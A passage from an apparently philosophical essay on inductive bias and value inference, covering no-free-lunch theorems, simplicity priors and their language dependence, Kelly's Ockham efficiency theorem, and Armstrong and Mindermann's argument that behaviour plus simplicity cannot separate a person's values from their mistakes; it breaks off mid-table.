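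The assumption also implies confident predictions about totals. Before seeing any choices, an observer who gives equal weight to every sequence of a thousand desserts is more than 99.8% sure that the man will take cake between 450 and 550 times. Yet people who nearly always take cake are not rare. Gerhard Schurz has pointed out that, over an infinite sequence, the same weighting makes it certain that the share of cake settles at one half and that no computer program could generate the sequence. He concludes that anyone who adopts this weighting is strongly biased, because they are sure in advance that the world is irregular. In 1995, Rao and colleagues described the uniform assumption as the definition of "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

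Wolpert anticipated this objection in the 1996 paper. He argued that any departure from uniformity could favour one algorithm as easily as its rival, and that the algorithms still perform equally well if we average over all possible distributions of problems. He concluded that the user of an algorithm has the burden of showing that the true distribution suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that an equal average over distributions needs a justification as much as an equal average over functions does. They think that Wolpert has the burden of defending the uniform assumption and that he has not done so.

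I think they are right about the burden, provided the claim at issue is that all algorithms are equivalent.

A weaker claim doesn't require averaging over situations. For every rule that draws conclusions from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove a version of this in their machine learning textbook. If the examples cover at most half of the possible inputs, then for any algorithm there is a situation in which its expected error is at least a quarter, while another algorithm makes no errors. The weaker claim is enough for Mitchell's conclusion, and the objection about uniformity doesn't apply to it.

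### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also question Wolpert's treatment of a learning algorithm as a function of the data only, with any inductive bias built in. They point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is the set of hypotheses (perhaps with prior weights) that the user considers for the problem. Often one can prove that such a method makes good use of whatever model it receives.

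Return to the canteen with twenty yes/no features, and let the model be the sets of meals that one can define by fixing some of them. There are about 3.5 billion such sets. Suppose that the man's tastes really are one of them and that he tries meals at random. A standard bound from statistical learning theory is that

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

observations are enough, where N is the number of sets in the model, ε is the error we will tolerate and δ is the risk of exceeding it. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, this comes to 250 meals out of a million. Any set in the model that fits all 250 answers will do. If the model contains every possible set of meals, the same formula asks for more than seven million observations, by which time the man would have tried nearly everything on the menu.

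Relative to the smaller model, keeping a set that fits the answers is a good rule, and keeping the set that fits worst is a bad one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation against anti-cross-validation in a similar way. A Bayesian learner is even simpler to defend, because its predictions are the best available according to its own prior.

None of this justifies the model itself. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, accepts that no model has an absolute justification, meaning a guarantee that it works well in every situation. In *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), which is about whether inductive biases also bring in moral or political values, he adds that no prior is neutral either, since every choice of prior expresses restrictive assumptions. If the man likes hot meals only when they are spicy or contain meat, the guarantee for 250 meals no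 longer holds, and the formula cannot reveal this. So model-relative justification justifies the step from assumptions and data to a conclusion, but the observer is still responsible for the assumptions.

### How far real data are from uniform

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, measure the structure of the data people actually want to learn from by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Nearly all random data are incompressible. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. If the labels in real datasets came from a uniform distribution, compressing them much would therefore be almost impossible.

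Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on several tables of data and two standard image collections, then used the networks to compress the labels. They included the compressed network and the decompression code in the total size, so a network could not achieve a small total just by memorising the labels. For most of the tables, the total was well below the size of the raw labels. The image labels also compressed enough to rule out, with very high confidence, that they had been drawn uniformly at random. They also rearranged tables about clicks and airline delays into the shape of images and trained networks designed for vision on them. These networks still fitted the correct labels better than random ones, which suggests that unrelated datasets share some structure and that the networks' bias suits it.

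That last finding matters most because Wolpert had already warned that we can't choose an algorithm just by knowing that problems are not uniformly distributed, since the departure from uniformity might favour any of them. Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence about which ones it favours. But researchers tend to collect data in which they expect to find a pattern, so these datasets may be more regular than the problems people generally face. Predicting what people will click on is also different from knowing what they want.

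*Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) concerns another kind of uniformity, in how often each input appears. If the man eats the same three meals nearly every day, a learner that has memorised his verdict on those three will rarely be wrong about his lunch, even though it knows nothing about the other five. The textbook version of the theorem, which also counts errors on familiar inputs, no longer holds when we know the inputs are this uneven. The paper proves a replacement using Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For values, this is relevant only to predicting familiar choices. People usually want to know someone's values in order to act for that person in a new situation, where memorised verdicts don't help.

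### Can experience supply the bias?

In practice an observer would also know something about other diners' tastes, but generalising from them to the man needs an inductive bias of its own, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If most diners like or dislike hot food as a whole, it seems sensible to expect the same of him, but the data alone do not justify this. Suppose the observer starts by giving equal weight to every way of assigning one of the 256 sets to each person, and then learns the complete tastes of a thousand people. All 256 sets are still equally likely for the next person.

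Ebtekar and colleagues argue that evolution also needs an initial bias to produce creatures that generalise. In their toy model, each creature in an infinite population carries a fixed function from 19 possible inputs to 19 possible outputs, and each day only those that give the right output for that day's input survive. After three days, every survivor is right about three inputs. But if the original population was spread evenly over all functions, only one in 19 of the survivors gets a new input right on the fourth day, the same rate as guessing at random. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real populations did favour some functions from the start, because simple mechanisms arise more easily than complicated ones, and they build their own proposal on a preference for short programs.

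Testing a guess doesn't solve this problem either. A learner could draw one of the eight remaining sets of tastes at random, check it against two further meals, and keep drawing until one passes. Two of the eight sets would pass, but they differ on the last meal. Ebtekar and colleagues add that a fixed rule for choosing among the hypotheses that fit would itself be an inductive bias.

### Needed, but not equally good

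There can still be reason to prefer one inductive bias to another. Suppose one learner predicts from "he likes hot meals" and a contrary learner makes the opposite prediction for each of the three untried meals. If the eight remaining sets have equal weight, each learner makes 1.5 errors on average. Under the milder prior described earlier, which gives half its weight to the 28 easily defined sets, the first learner makes about 0.8 errors on average and the contrary one about 2.2. Anyone who thinks that people's tastes are even slightly more likely to follow the features of a meal than to go against them therefore has a reason to prefer the first learner. Mitchell's argument provides no evidence for or against that opinion.

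Some learners can be better than others even when none is best. Gordon Belot (2021), whose theorems Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, compared rules for predicting endless sequences by the situations in which each succeeds, without averaging over anything. In several such settings, he found that for every rule there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in some further situations as well. The conclusion that all inductive biases are equally good depends on the uniform average, which assumes that the man's next meal has nothing to do with his last.

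## Whether choosing the simplest hypothesis is a neutral rule

Whether a preference for simple hypotheses is neutral depends on how we measure simplicity. If a learner must have some inductive bias, this preference looks like a good candidate for the fairest one. Philosophers and scientists have long recommended it as Ockham's razor, and it does not refer to anyone's interests. The proposal to keep the shortest hypotheses that fit the data and break ties at random relies mainly on this preference.

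### Simplicity as length

Kolmogorov complexity, used above to measure structure in data, can also rank hypotheses. Let K_L(x) be the length of the shortest program for x in a language L whose programs are strings of 0s and 1s. A million zeros have low complexity because a two-line loop prints them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million. To rank reward functions, we write each one as a program.

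The simplicity prior gives a hypothesis h the weight 2^(−K(h)), so each extra bit in the shortest program for h halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, allows any decreasing function of K for the weight and gives 2^(−K) only as an example.

K depends on the language, but only up to a point. By the invariance theorem, any two general-purpose languages L and M have a constant c such that, for every x,

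|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in L that runs programs written in M. Putting it in front of the shortest M-program for x gives an L-program for x, so K_L(x) is at most K_M(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with L and M swapped, and neither interpreter depends on x. The choice of language therefore hardly matters for objects with a complexity in the billions.

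### Two languages for the same desserts

Hypotheses about lunch are much shorter than that. Suppose the five lunches ran from Monday to Friday, and assume for now that the man takes the dessert he wants on 80% of days. Under one reward function, he wants cake every day. Under another, he wants cake up to this Friday and fruit from next Monday on. He wants cake at all five lunches under both, so they fit the observed run equally well. But the chance that he takes cake next Monday is 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second.

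Now suppose a small language has two words, "cake" (written 0) and "fruit" (written 1). The first digit of a program shows how many words follow. If it is 0, one word follows, which is the dessert he always wants. If it is 1, two words follow, which are the dessert he wants up to Friday and the one he wants from Monday on. So 00 means "always cake", and 101 means "cake up to Friday, then fruit".

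A second language has the same grammar but different words. "Cruit" (0) means cake up to Friday and fruit from Monday on, and "frake" (1) means fruit up to Friday and cake from Monday on. In this language, 00 means "always cruit". To express "always cake", one has to write 101, "cruit up to Friday, then frake".

| What the man wants | Shortest program in the first language | Shortest program in the second language |
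|---|---|---|
| Cake every day | 00 | 101 |
| Fruit every day | 01 | 110 |
| Cake up to Friday, then fruit | 101 | 00 |
| Fruit up to Friday, then cake | 110 | 01 |

Complexities differ by at most one bit between the two languages, so c is 1. But an observer who keeps the shortest hypothesis that fits will expect cake on Monday when using the first language and fruit when using the second. Weighting the two hypotheses by 2^(−K) reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it, since the chance of cake on Monday is still 0.6 in the first language and 0.4 in the second.

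"Cruit" is modelled on "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman made famous in 1955. An emerald is grue if it is green and somebody has already observed it, or blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two hypotheses predict different colours for the next emerald. The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" is a weak reason to dismiss it, because somebody who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", just as a speaker of the second dessert language would to define "cake".

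Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, makes the same point about programs. In the programming language Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On what he calls a "gruesome" machine, the order is reversed. Nobody programs on gruesome machines, which explains why people who share ordinary languages mostly agree about what is simple, but their agreement shows only that they share a bias. Even ordinary languages are far apart in this respect, since a Python interpreter written in another language would take up thousands of bits, and the two hypotheses about the man differ by only one bit.

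The reversal can be as large as we like. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string s of a million random bits, for which an ordinary language has no short program. He then defines a new language in which the program 0 outputs s, and any ordinary program runs as before if a 1 is put in front of it. The new language can still compute everything the ordinary one can, with programs only one bit longer, but the complexity of s drops from about a million bits to 1.

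A longer version of the trick puts any n hypotheses into any order. We give them the programs 0, 10, 110 and so on, and put n 1s in front of every old program. The n hypotheses now have complexities 1, 2, 3 and so on, in the order we chose. This doesn't contradict the invariance theorem. As Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction*, the theorem is reassuring if we first fix two languages and then look at longer and longer sequences. If we fix the sequence first and then choose the languages, the difference between the complexities they assign to it can be any size.

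### The search for a natural language

Müller wanted to remove this dependence. He noticed that his artificial language can imitate the ordinary one by adding a single bit, but the ordinary one needs all million bits of s to imitate the artificial one. Perhaps unnatural machines are those that are hard for other machines to imitate. He therefore considered a random walk among all general-purpose machines. At each step, a coin toss fixes the first bit of the current machine's input, and the walk moves to the resulting machine, which takes the rest of the input. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine settled to a fixed value in the long run, that share would measure how natural the machine is. Averaging complexity over all the machines, weighted by those shares, would then give a measure that depends on no particular language.

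The walk does not settle into stable long-run shares. Müller constructs an endless series of machines in which each leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk may follow the series forever without returning. Some smaller families do have stable long-run shares, which removes part of the dependence. But relabelling the outputs of every machine in such a family produces another family that works equally well, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. Müller argues that every other attempt to remove the dependence will face the same problem. The dessert languages are a small example, since swapping "cake every day" with "cake up to Friday, then fruit", and "fruit every day" with "fruit up to Friday, then cake", in the outputs of the first language produces the second.

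Another idea is to accept only languages that have a short interpreter in some reference language. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) object that this only moves the choice to the reference language. Hutter, a leading proponent of the simplicity prior, called identifying natural machines the most important open problem on his list, and probably the hardest, in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009).

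### Infinitely many hypotheses cannot have equal weight

Someone who accepts that simplicity is relative to a language can still argue that we have to favour simplicity in some language. There are infinitely many possible reward functions, and a uniform prior over them is impossible because the probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity instead of 1. At most 1/ε hypotheses can have a probability of ε or more, so at most a hundred can have 1% or more. Since a language has only finitely many programs of any given length, sufficiently long hypotheses have to be improbable.

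The proof is sound, but it gives very little support for favoring simple hypotheses. The weights must approach zero along any ordering of the hypotheses, even one with complex hypotheses near the front. The proof also doesn't constrain the first billion entries. A prior can give 0.9 to a hypothesis a million bits long and divide the remaining 0.1 among the others. If the observer considers only a finite set, such as the 256 possible tastes in main courses, the argument doesn't apply.

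Ray Solomonoff, who introduced this kind of prior in the 1960s, had a more direct motivation. He considered how likely a machine is to produce each output when its program is chosen by fair coin tosses. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so objects with short programs are likely outputs, even though all strings of tosses of the same length are equally likely. In the first dessert language, the tosses produce "cake every day" with probability 3/8, from the programs 00 and 100, and "cake up to Friday, then fruit" with probability 1/8. In the second language, the same fair coin gives these two outputs the opposite probabilities, 1/8 and 3/8.

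Sterkenburg adds that the coin need not be fair either, because a biased coin gives exactly the same collection of priors when the choice of machine varies. With a coin that gives a 1 on 90% of tosses, ten 1s in a row have a probability of 0.35 and two 0s in a row only 0.01, so a program's probability no longer depends on its length alone. If we can describe the same priors without mentioning short programs, short programs are probably not the reason the priors work.

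### Solomonoff's limit on prediction errors

That they work is a theorem. Let an observer predict desserts by averaging over all hypotheses, using the weights w(h). The probability ξ(x) that this average gives to a run of desserts x is

ξ(x) = Σ w(h) · P(x | h), summed over all h,

which is at least w(h) · P(x | h) for any single h. Taking minus the logarithm to base 2 of both sides gives

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log P(x | h) + log(1/w(h)).

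The left-hand side is the observer's total loss in bits, where giving probability 1/2 to what actually happened adds one bit and giving it 1/8 adds three. However many lunches the observer watches, this total is at most log(1/w(h)) bits more than the loss of someone who believed h from the start. Under the simplicity prior, that limit is K(h), so if the truth takes 20 bits to write down, the observer loses at most 20 bits more than someone who knew it all along. If the man also follows a fixed rule with no chance in it, the observer makes at most about 20 wrong predictions, since each one adds at least a bit.

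This guarantee holds for every sequence and doesn't average over possible worlds, so the objections to Wolpert's uniform average don't apply to it. But the proof doesn't depend on simplicity. If the true hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−20) for a reason other than its length, the limit is still 20 bits. A prior does well when it favours the true hypothesis, whether that hypothesis is short or long. In Sterkenburg's analysis, what matters is that every candidate has positive weight, and he doesn't see what Occam's razor adds. The theorem is therefore a good argument for considering many hypotheses, but it gives little reason to rank them by length.

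The limit on errors can also be too high to be useful. Leike and Hutter point out that when the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the limit doesn't guarantee fewer than m errors in m predictions. If the man's habits take 300 bits to describe and he has 250 lunches a year, the observer could be wrong about every lunch for a year without exceeding the limit.

The guarantee also does not carry over to a method that keeps only the shortest hypothesis, dropping it when it fails and moving on to the next. Up to 2^K programs can be as short as the truth or shorter, so in the worst case the method makes 2^K − 1 errors before it reaches the truth. For K = 20, that is 1,048,575. Solomonoff avoided this by keeping every hypothesis that fits the data, a principle usually credited to Epicurus.

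Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* treats every induction problem as one of predicting a sequence. This description fits value inference badly, because hypotheses about different values can make the same predictions. "He wants cake" and "he wants fruit but is weak-willed" both predict that he will choose the same desserts, so a limit on prediction errors gives no reason to prefer either.

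### When the learner also acts

A canteen that learns what people want will also decide what to serve, so a bad choice of the language used to measure simplicity can do lasting damage. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts with a simplicity prior and takes the action with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, they construct a general-purpose language that makes AIXI stick to that policy almost whatever happens.

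Suppose the agent runs the kitchen, its policy is to serve porridge, and it receives a daily reward between 0 and 1 for how satisfied the diners are. In the language, a very short program describes a world that behaves normally as long as the kitchen serves porridge, but where nobody is ever satisfied again once it serves another dish. If this world has about 99% of the prior weight, the agent expects a reward below 0.01 from any other dish, so it keeps serving porridge as long as it expects more than 0.01 from porridge. It therefore never sees what happens after another dish, and the 99% never changes. Running any program of the ordinary language takes only seven extra bits in this language, so the problem can arise without an enormous interpreter.

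Leike and Hutter also construct a language in which every action looks equally good for the agent's whole lifetime. They regard both languages as unnatural and suggest that such failures could guide the search for natural ones. Making the agent explore partly solves the problem. Tor Lattimore designed an exploring agent whose results approach the best possible on average, whatever the language. But it has to try actions that it predicts are very likely to be expensive or dangerous. A canteen could perhaps experiment this way with desserts, but not with nuts, because some diners may be allergic.

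### Agreement in the long run

For learners that only predict, a stronger answer to the problem of language is that the choice of language would matter only at first. All of Solomonoff's priors give positive probability to the same events. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that when two observers with such priors watch the same sequence, the largest difference between their probabilities almost certainly approaches zero.

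"At first" may last a long time. A few lunches next week will show whether the man wants cake or cruit, but a similar word switches a week later, and another a week after that. Neth notes that after any finite number of green emeralds, the theorem still provides no reason to expect green rather than grue. He is willing to grant the value of long-run agreement, however, because his main objection is different.

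No algorithm can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so no person or machine can use Solomonoff's priors exactly. The rule "keep the shortest hypothesis that fits" has the same problem if the hypotheses can be arbitrary programs. The usual answer is to approximate, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that we cannot combine this answer with the appeal to long-run agreement.

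The reason is an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. If a computer can calculate an observer's forecasts, a contrary diner could calculate each day's forecast and order the dessert that the observer thinks less likely, or fruit if the chances are even. His orders follow a computable rule, but the observer never gives more than an even chance to his next order, and so gives his complete sequence of orders a probability of zero. Every computable prior gives some computable sequence a probability of zero in this way, and the sequences can differ between two priors. When they do, the theorem about agreement no longer applies, and two observers who approximate in different ways may move towards complete disagreement while watching the same lunches.

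We could insist that all acceptable approximations share their blind spots, but that would exclude some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid. A referee of Neth's paper suggested that an observer's real probabilities could be the incomputable ones, with the approximations only a way of calculating and reporting them. Neth doubts that any physical agent can have probabilities that it cannot compute. Sterkenburg also objects that the advice to approximate Solomonoff's ideal doesn't rule out any computable method, because we can always choose a language and a time limit that make the method an approximation of the ideal.

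Neth's argument shows that approximations aren't guaranteed to agree, but not that sensible ones often disagree about ordinary data.

### Fewer changes of mind

The philosopher of science Kevin Kelly defends simplicity without relying on a prior or program lengths. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, Kelly (2005) reviews the textbook defences and finds all of them "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". His own defence concerns how often an inquirer has to retract an opinion before reaching the truth.

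Suppose the canteen wants to know how many of its desserts the man likes. He will eventually reveal each one he likes, but nobody knows when, and so far he has revealed one. An observer who follows Ockham's razor answers "one" and changes to "two" if he reveals a second. A bolder observer answers "two" immediately. If he doesn't reveal a second, the bolder observer must eventually switch to "one", because otherwise they would never reach the truth about a man who likes only one dessert. But he might reveal a second after that, and they would have to switch back to "two". They would then have changed their mind twice, and the first observer only once.

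Kelly proved that scientists who follow Ockham's razor retract their opinions less often and sooner than competitors who do not. The theorem compares worst cases, since a bold observer might be lucky. Kelly and Conor Mayo-Wilson extended the result to inquirers who choose their answers partly at random. The forum post *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* explains the theorem as a game between Science and Nature. One objection in the discussion under the post was that the rules and a hostile Nature seem designed to favor the razor. The reply was that Kelly at least doesn't assume that simple theories are probable, which would be circular.

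Kelly's defence avoids circularity, but as a result it gives no reason to believe the simple answer. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, argues that the justification does not warrant confidence in what the recommended theory claims about the world. The cautious observer still has no evidence that the man likes only one dessert. The simple answer only risks less backtracking, which doesn't help much if the canteen has to order next month's desserts today.

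The theorem also can't support the 2^(−K) prior, because it uses a different kind of simplicity. Kelly, in *Ockham, Complexity, and Truth*, derives simplicity from the structure of the question, and complains that researchers who use program length have not explained why their bias helps to find the truth better than other biases would. He also assumes that the observations will eventually settle the question, but no number of observed lunches can distinguish a preference for cake from weakness of will.

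### Simplicity has worked so far

People probably trust simplicity mainly because it has served them well. The compression experiments described earlier support this, since the real data were far more regular than chance would make them. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) found a matching preference in neural networks. A network with random parameters computes simple functions much more often than complicated ones. The probability of each function is roughly proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity, estimated with a standard compression method. They suggest that this helps explain why such networks generalise so well from structured data.

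Using the record to justify the razor in general has a weakness, because inferring future success from past success is itself an induction. "Simple hypotheses succeed" and "simple hypotheses succeed up to Friday" fit the record equally well, and we prefer the first because it is simpler. The record also covers only particular measures of simplicity and particular kinds of data. Sterkenburg finds the result about networks interesting because it is specific in this way, identifying one bias that suits one kind of data. He sees no gain in treating it as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity.

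Even in a fixed language, simple patterns are not always probable. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines processes that produce some simple outputs only rarely. For one very basic kind of machine, predictions based on complexity were just 63% accurate. The paper concludes that Occam's razor remains valid but that the argument for it is "somewhat weakened".

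Statisticians have a more specific reason to prefer simple models. Complicated ones tend to fit the noise in the data. Suppose the man's chance of taking cake rises steadily from 0.70 on Mondays to 0.90 on Fridays, and the observer has watched him for one week. Estimating each weekday's chance from its single lunch gives an average squared error of 0.155. Using the share of all five lunches at which he took cake as the estimate for every day gives 0.036, so the simple model predicts much better even though it wrongly assumes that his chance is the same every day.

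That example would work equally well if the observer knew that the chances differed by weekday. Such arguments, as Kelly says, concern accurate prediction and not finding the true theory. He adds that even the predictions can go badly wrong when a new policy changes the situation. If the canteen moves the fruit to the front of the counter, a summary of last week's choices may be a poor guide to next week's, and the man's reasons for choosing matter again.

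### A preference relative to a language

Preferring simpler hypotheses does not exclude any prior until someone fixes the language in which simplicity is measured. For any prior w, there is a code that gives each hypothesis h a length of about log₂(1/w(h)) bits, so w is approximately the simplicity prior for that code. For example, a cake supplier who gives "he wants cake" a weight of 1/2 and "he wants fruit" a weight of 1/1,024 can claim to follow Ockham's razor by using a language in which the first hypothesis takes one bit and the second takes ten.

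An advantage of keeping the shortest hypothesis is that the language can be fixed before anyone sees the lunches, so its supplier cannot tailor it to the result. In an ordinary language, preferring the shortest hypothesis will also often predict well, because people's habits, like most of the data people collect, tend to have regularities that ordinary words describe briefly. But the language still needs some built-in words, and whoever chooses them influences whether the shortest hypothesis is that the man wants cake or that he wants cruit.

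## Why behaviour and simplicity do not separate values from mistakes

Even if the observer has settled on an ordinary language for hypotheses and can watch the man for as long as they like, preferring short hypotheses may not reveal what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, for an observer who knows the man's whole policy π, including everything he would say. Such an observer can predict him perfectly, so watching another lunch would add nothing. The observer still has to split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R, with p(R) = π.

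In the model, R gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1, and the policy involves no chance. So we can assume the man takes cake from Monday to Thursday and fruit on Friday, every week.

### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. A man with this planner could want soup and still take cake four days a week. Even complete knowledge of his behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

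Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers reward functions from behaviour, already knew of two milder problems. One is that doubling every value in R doesn't change which actions are best. This is harmless because the man's ranking of the options stays the same. The other is that when someone always acts optimally, several reward functions may explain what they do in one environment. An observer can often tell these apart by watching the person in other environments, but that may not work for someone who makes mistakes, because the mistakes can differ between environments.

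A Bayesian observer also needs something that behaviour doesn't supply. The probability of the policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summed over all planners p,

and the weights P(p) have to come from the observer. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

The ambiguity matters to anyone who has to act on the man's behalf. Let V_R(σ) be the total reward that a helper's policy σ earns according to R. The helper's regret is the shortfall from the best possible policy:

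Reg(σ, R) = max V_R − V_R(σ).

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for every σ there is some R on which the regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy has on any reward function. A short proof uses a reward function and its negative:

1. Let M be the largest possible regret, and let R* be a reward function on which some policy has it. M is then the gap between the best and the worst policy on R*.
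2. On R*, the helper's regret is the distance from σ up to the best policy.
3. On −R*, the best and worst policies change places, so the helper's regret is the distance from σ down to the policy that was worst on R*.
4. These two distances add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

For example, a helper who always serves cake has a regret of 2 if the man values cake at −1 and fruit at 1. A helper who tosses a coin has an average regret of at most 1, half as much. If every reward function is still possible, no policy can guarantee a lower average regret.

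### Three explanations that fit anybody

The planner in the one-line proof ignores its reward function, so we can give it the simplest one there is, with a value of 0 for everything. Armstrong and Mindermann build two more pairs from the policy alone, and they call all three degenerate. For the man in the canteen, the pairs look like this:

| Explanation | How he chooses | Cake, Mon–Thu | Fruit, Mon–Thu | Cake, Fri | Fruit, Fri |
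|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to do exactly what he does | Takes the dessert with the highest value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| He wants to do anything but what he does | Takes the dessert with the lowest value | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| He wants nothing | Takes the same desserts whatever their values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three pairs predict every dessert correctly, but they have very different implications for a helper. A helper who accepts "he wants to do exactly what he does" will leave the man to his routine. One who accepts "he wants to do anything but what he does" will try to stop him at every meal. If the helper accepts "he wants nothing", any action is equally acceptable.

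An observer who prefers short hypotheses might hope to avoid such explanations, since a preference for simplicity does help with many other problems of this kind. However, the degenerate pairs are among the shortest that fit. The proof, which measures length by Kolmogorov complexity, K, has three steps:

1. Take the shortest pair (p, R) that fits. Its program also gives us the policy, because we can apply p to R.
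2. A short further instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair. An example is "give 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, and choose the highest value".
3. If such instructions take at most c bits, then K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

So each degenerate pair is within c bits of the minimum. In ordinary programming languages c should be small, because "choose the highest value" needs only a loop and a comparison. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that other languages are possible, including one in which the correct pair is the program 0.

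The size of c matters because, with weights of 2^(−K), a pair that is 20 bits longer than another has about a millionth of its weight. In the NIPS reviews of the paper (2018), a reviewer for this leading machine-learning conference asked for an upper limit on the corresponding constant in an earlier draft, because the number of pairs within such a margin grows exponentially with its size. The proof therefore shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not that they are simpler than the correct pair.

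### Opposite values are equally simple

The same method produces a rival for every explanation, including the sensible ones. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every value and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) fits the policy, so does (−p, −R), because the two reversals cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Adding or removing two minus signs takes only a few bits, so simplicity can hardly distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

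The two original explanations of the lunches were that he wants cake and that he wants fruit but is weak-willed. They are related in this way, and neither is especially far-fetched.

Armstrong and Mindermann give another example, from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as though his is stronger. She calls instead of folding, so they will compare cards. She may want Bob's money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites, but in both she acts sensibly given what she believes.

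### Are sensible explanations longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible pair, one that agrees with human judgements about what is rational, is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. They don't prove it, and they note that a formal definition of "sensible" would probably already solve the problem. We can state what the conjecture requires using a standard identity, which holds up to a small error:

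K(p, R) = K(π) + the extra bits needed to get from π to (p, R).

For a degenerate pair, the extra bits number at most c. The conjecture is that a sensible pair needs many more.

One reason to believe this is that a sensible pair contains detailed information about mistakes. In one experiment, people's offers for goods shifted towards the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect called anchoring. A sensible pair has to specify how strong the effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how susceptible this person is. The degenerate pairs need none of this, because in two of them the man never makes a mistake and in the third he always does the worst thing he could.

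This argument shows that a sensible pair is long, but π is also long and could already contain the information. A better argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake even when they know what someone did. In a 1984 study, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. How someone splits the man's policy therefore seems to depend partly on who they are, and his policy doesn't contain that information.

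Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for inferring values from behaviour. The NIPS reviewer who had asked about the constant also thought at first that the conjecture needed more support, but found the authors' reply convincing. The reviewer was less impressed by the regret theorem, which closely follows Everitt and colleagues, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to give the simplicity result more prominence.

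If the conjecture is true, the proposed method of keeping the shortest hypotheses and breaking ties at random will discard the sensible explanation before the random step.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to help much. One suggestion is to count running time as well as length. "He wants to do exactly what he does" then looks slow, because the planner has to run π once for every available action. But "he wants nothing" takes barely longer to run than π. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a way to speed up the other degenerate pairs, provided that the planner can read the reward function's program.

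Another suggestion is to limit the length of only the planner or only the reward function. That would favour the three degenerate pairs, each of which has an extremely short planner or reward function. Requiring the two parts to be about equally long would exclude those pairs but still allow mixtures, such as a man who wants nothing on some days and wants to do exactly what he does on the others.

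### A mistake or a taste?

The degenerate pairs are so odd that one might exclude them by hand. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) describes a case where the rival explanations are more ordinary. A man bids for chocolate in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so his best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to him. Before each sale, the announcer mentions a high or a low number at random.

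Suppose he bids €50 for milk chocolate after hearing a high number and €30 after hearing a low one. For dark chocolate, he bids €40 and €20. The obvious explanation is that milk chocolate is worth €40 to him and dark chocolate €30, and that anchoring moves each bid by €10. But he may not be making a mistake, because he may enjoy naming prices close to numbers he has just heard, and that enjoyment may be worth €10 to him.

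It isn't even certain that he prefers milk chocolate. The announcer describes it as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour". Suppose dark chocolate is really worth €40 to him and milk chocolate €30, but "sweet" raises his bid by €10 and "sour" lowers it by €10. The bids would be the same as before. The effect of the words could be a mistake, or he could really enjoy chocolate more when someone calls it sweet. This gives six explanations of the same bids:

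| Chocolate he prefers, words aside | Effect of the number | Effect of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | Mistake | None |
| Milk | Taste | None |
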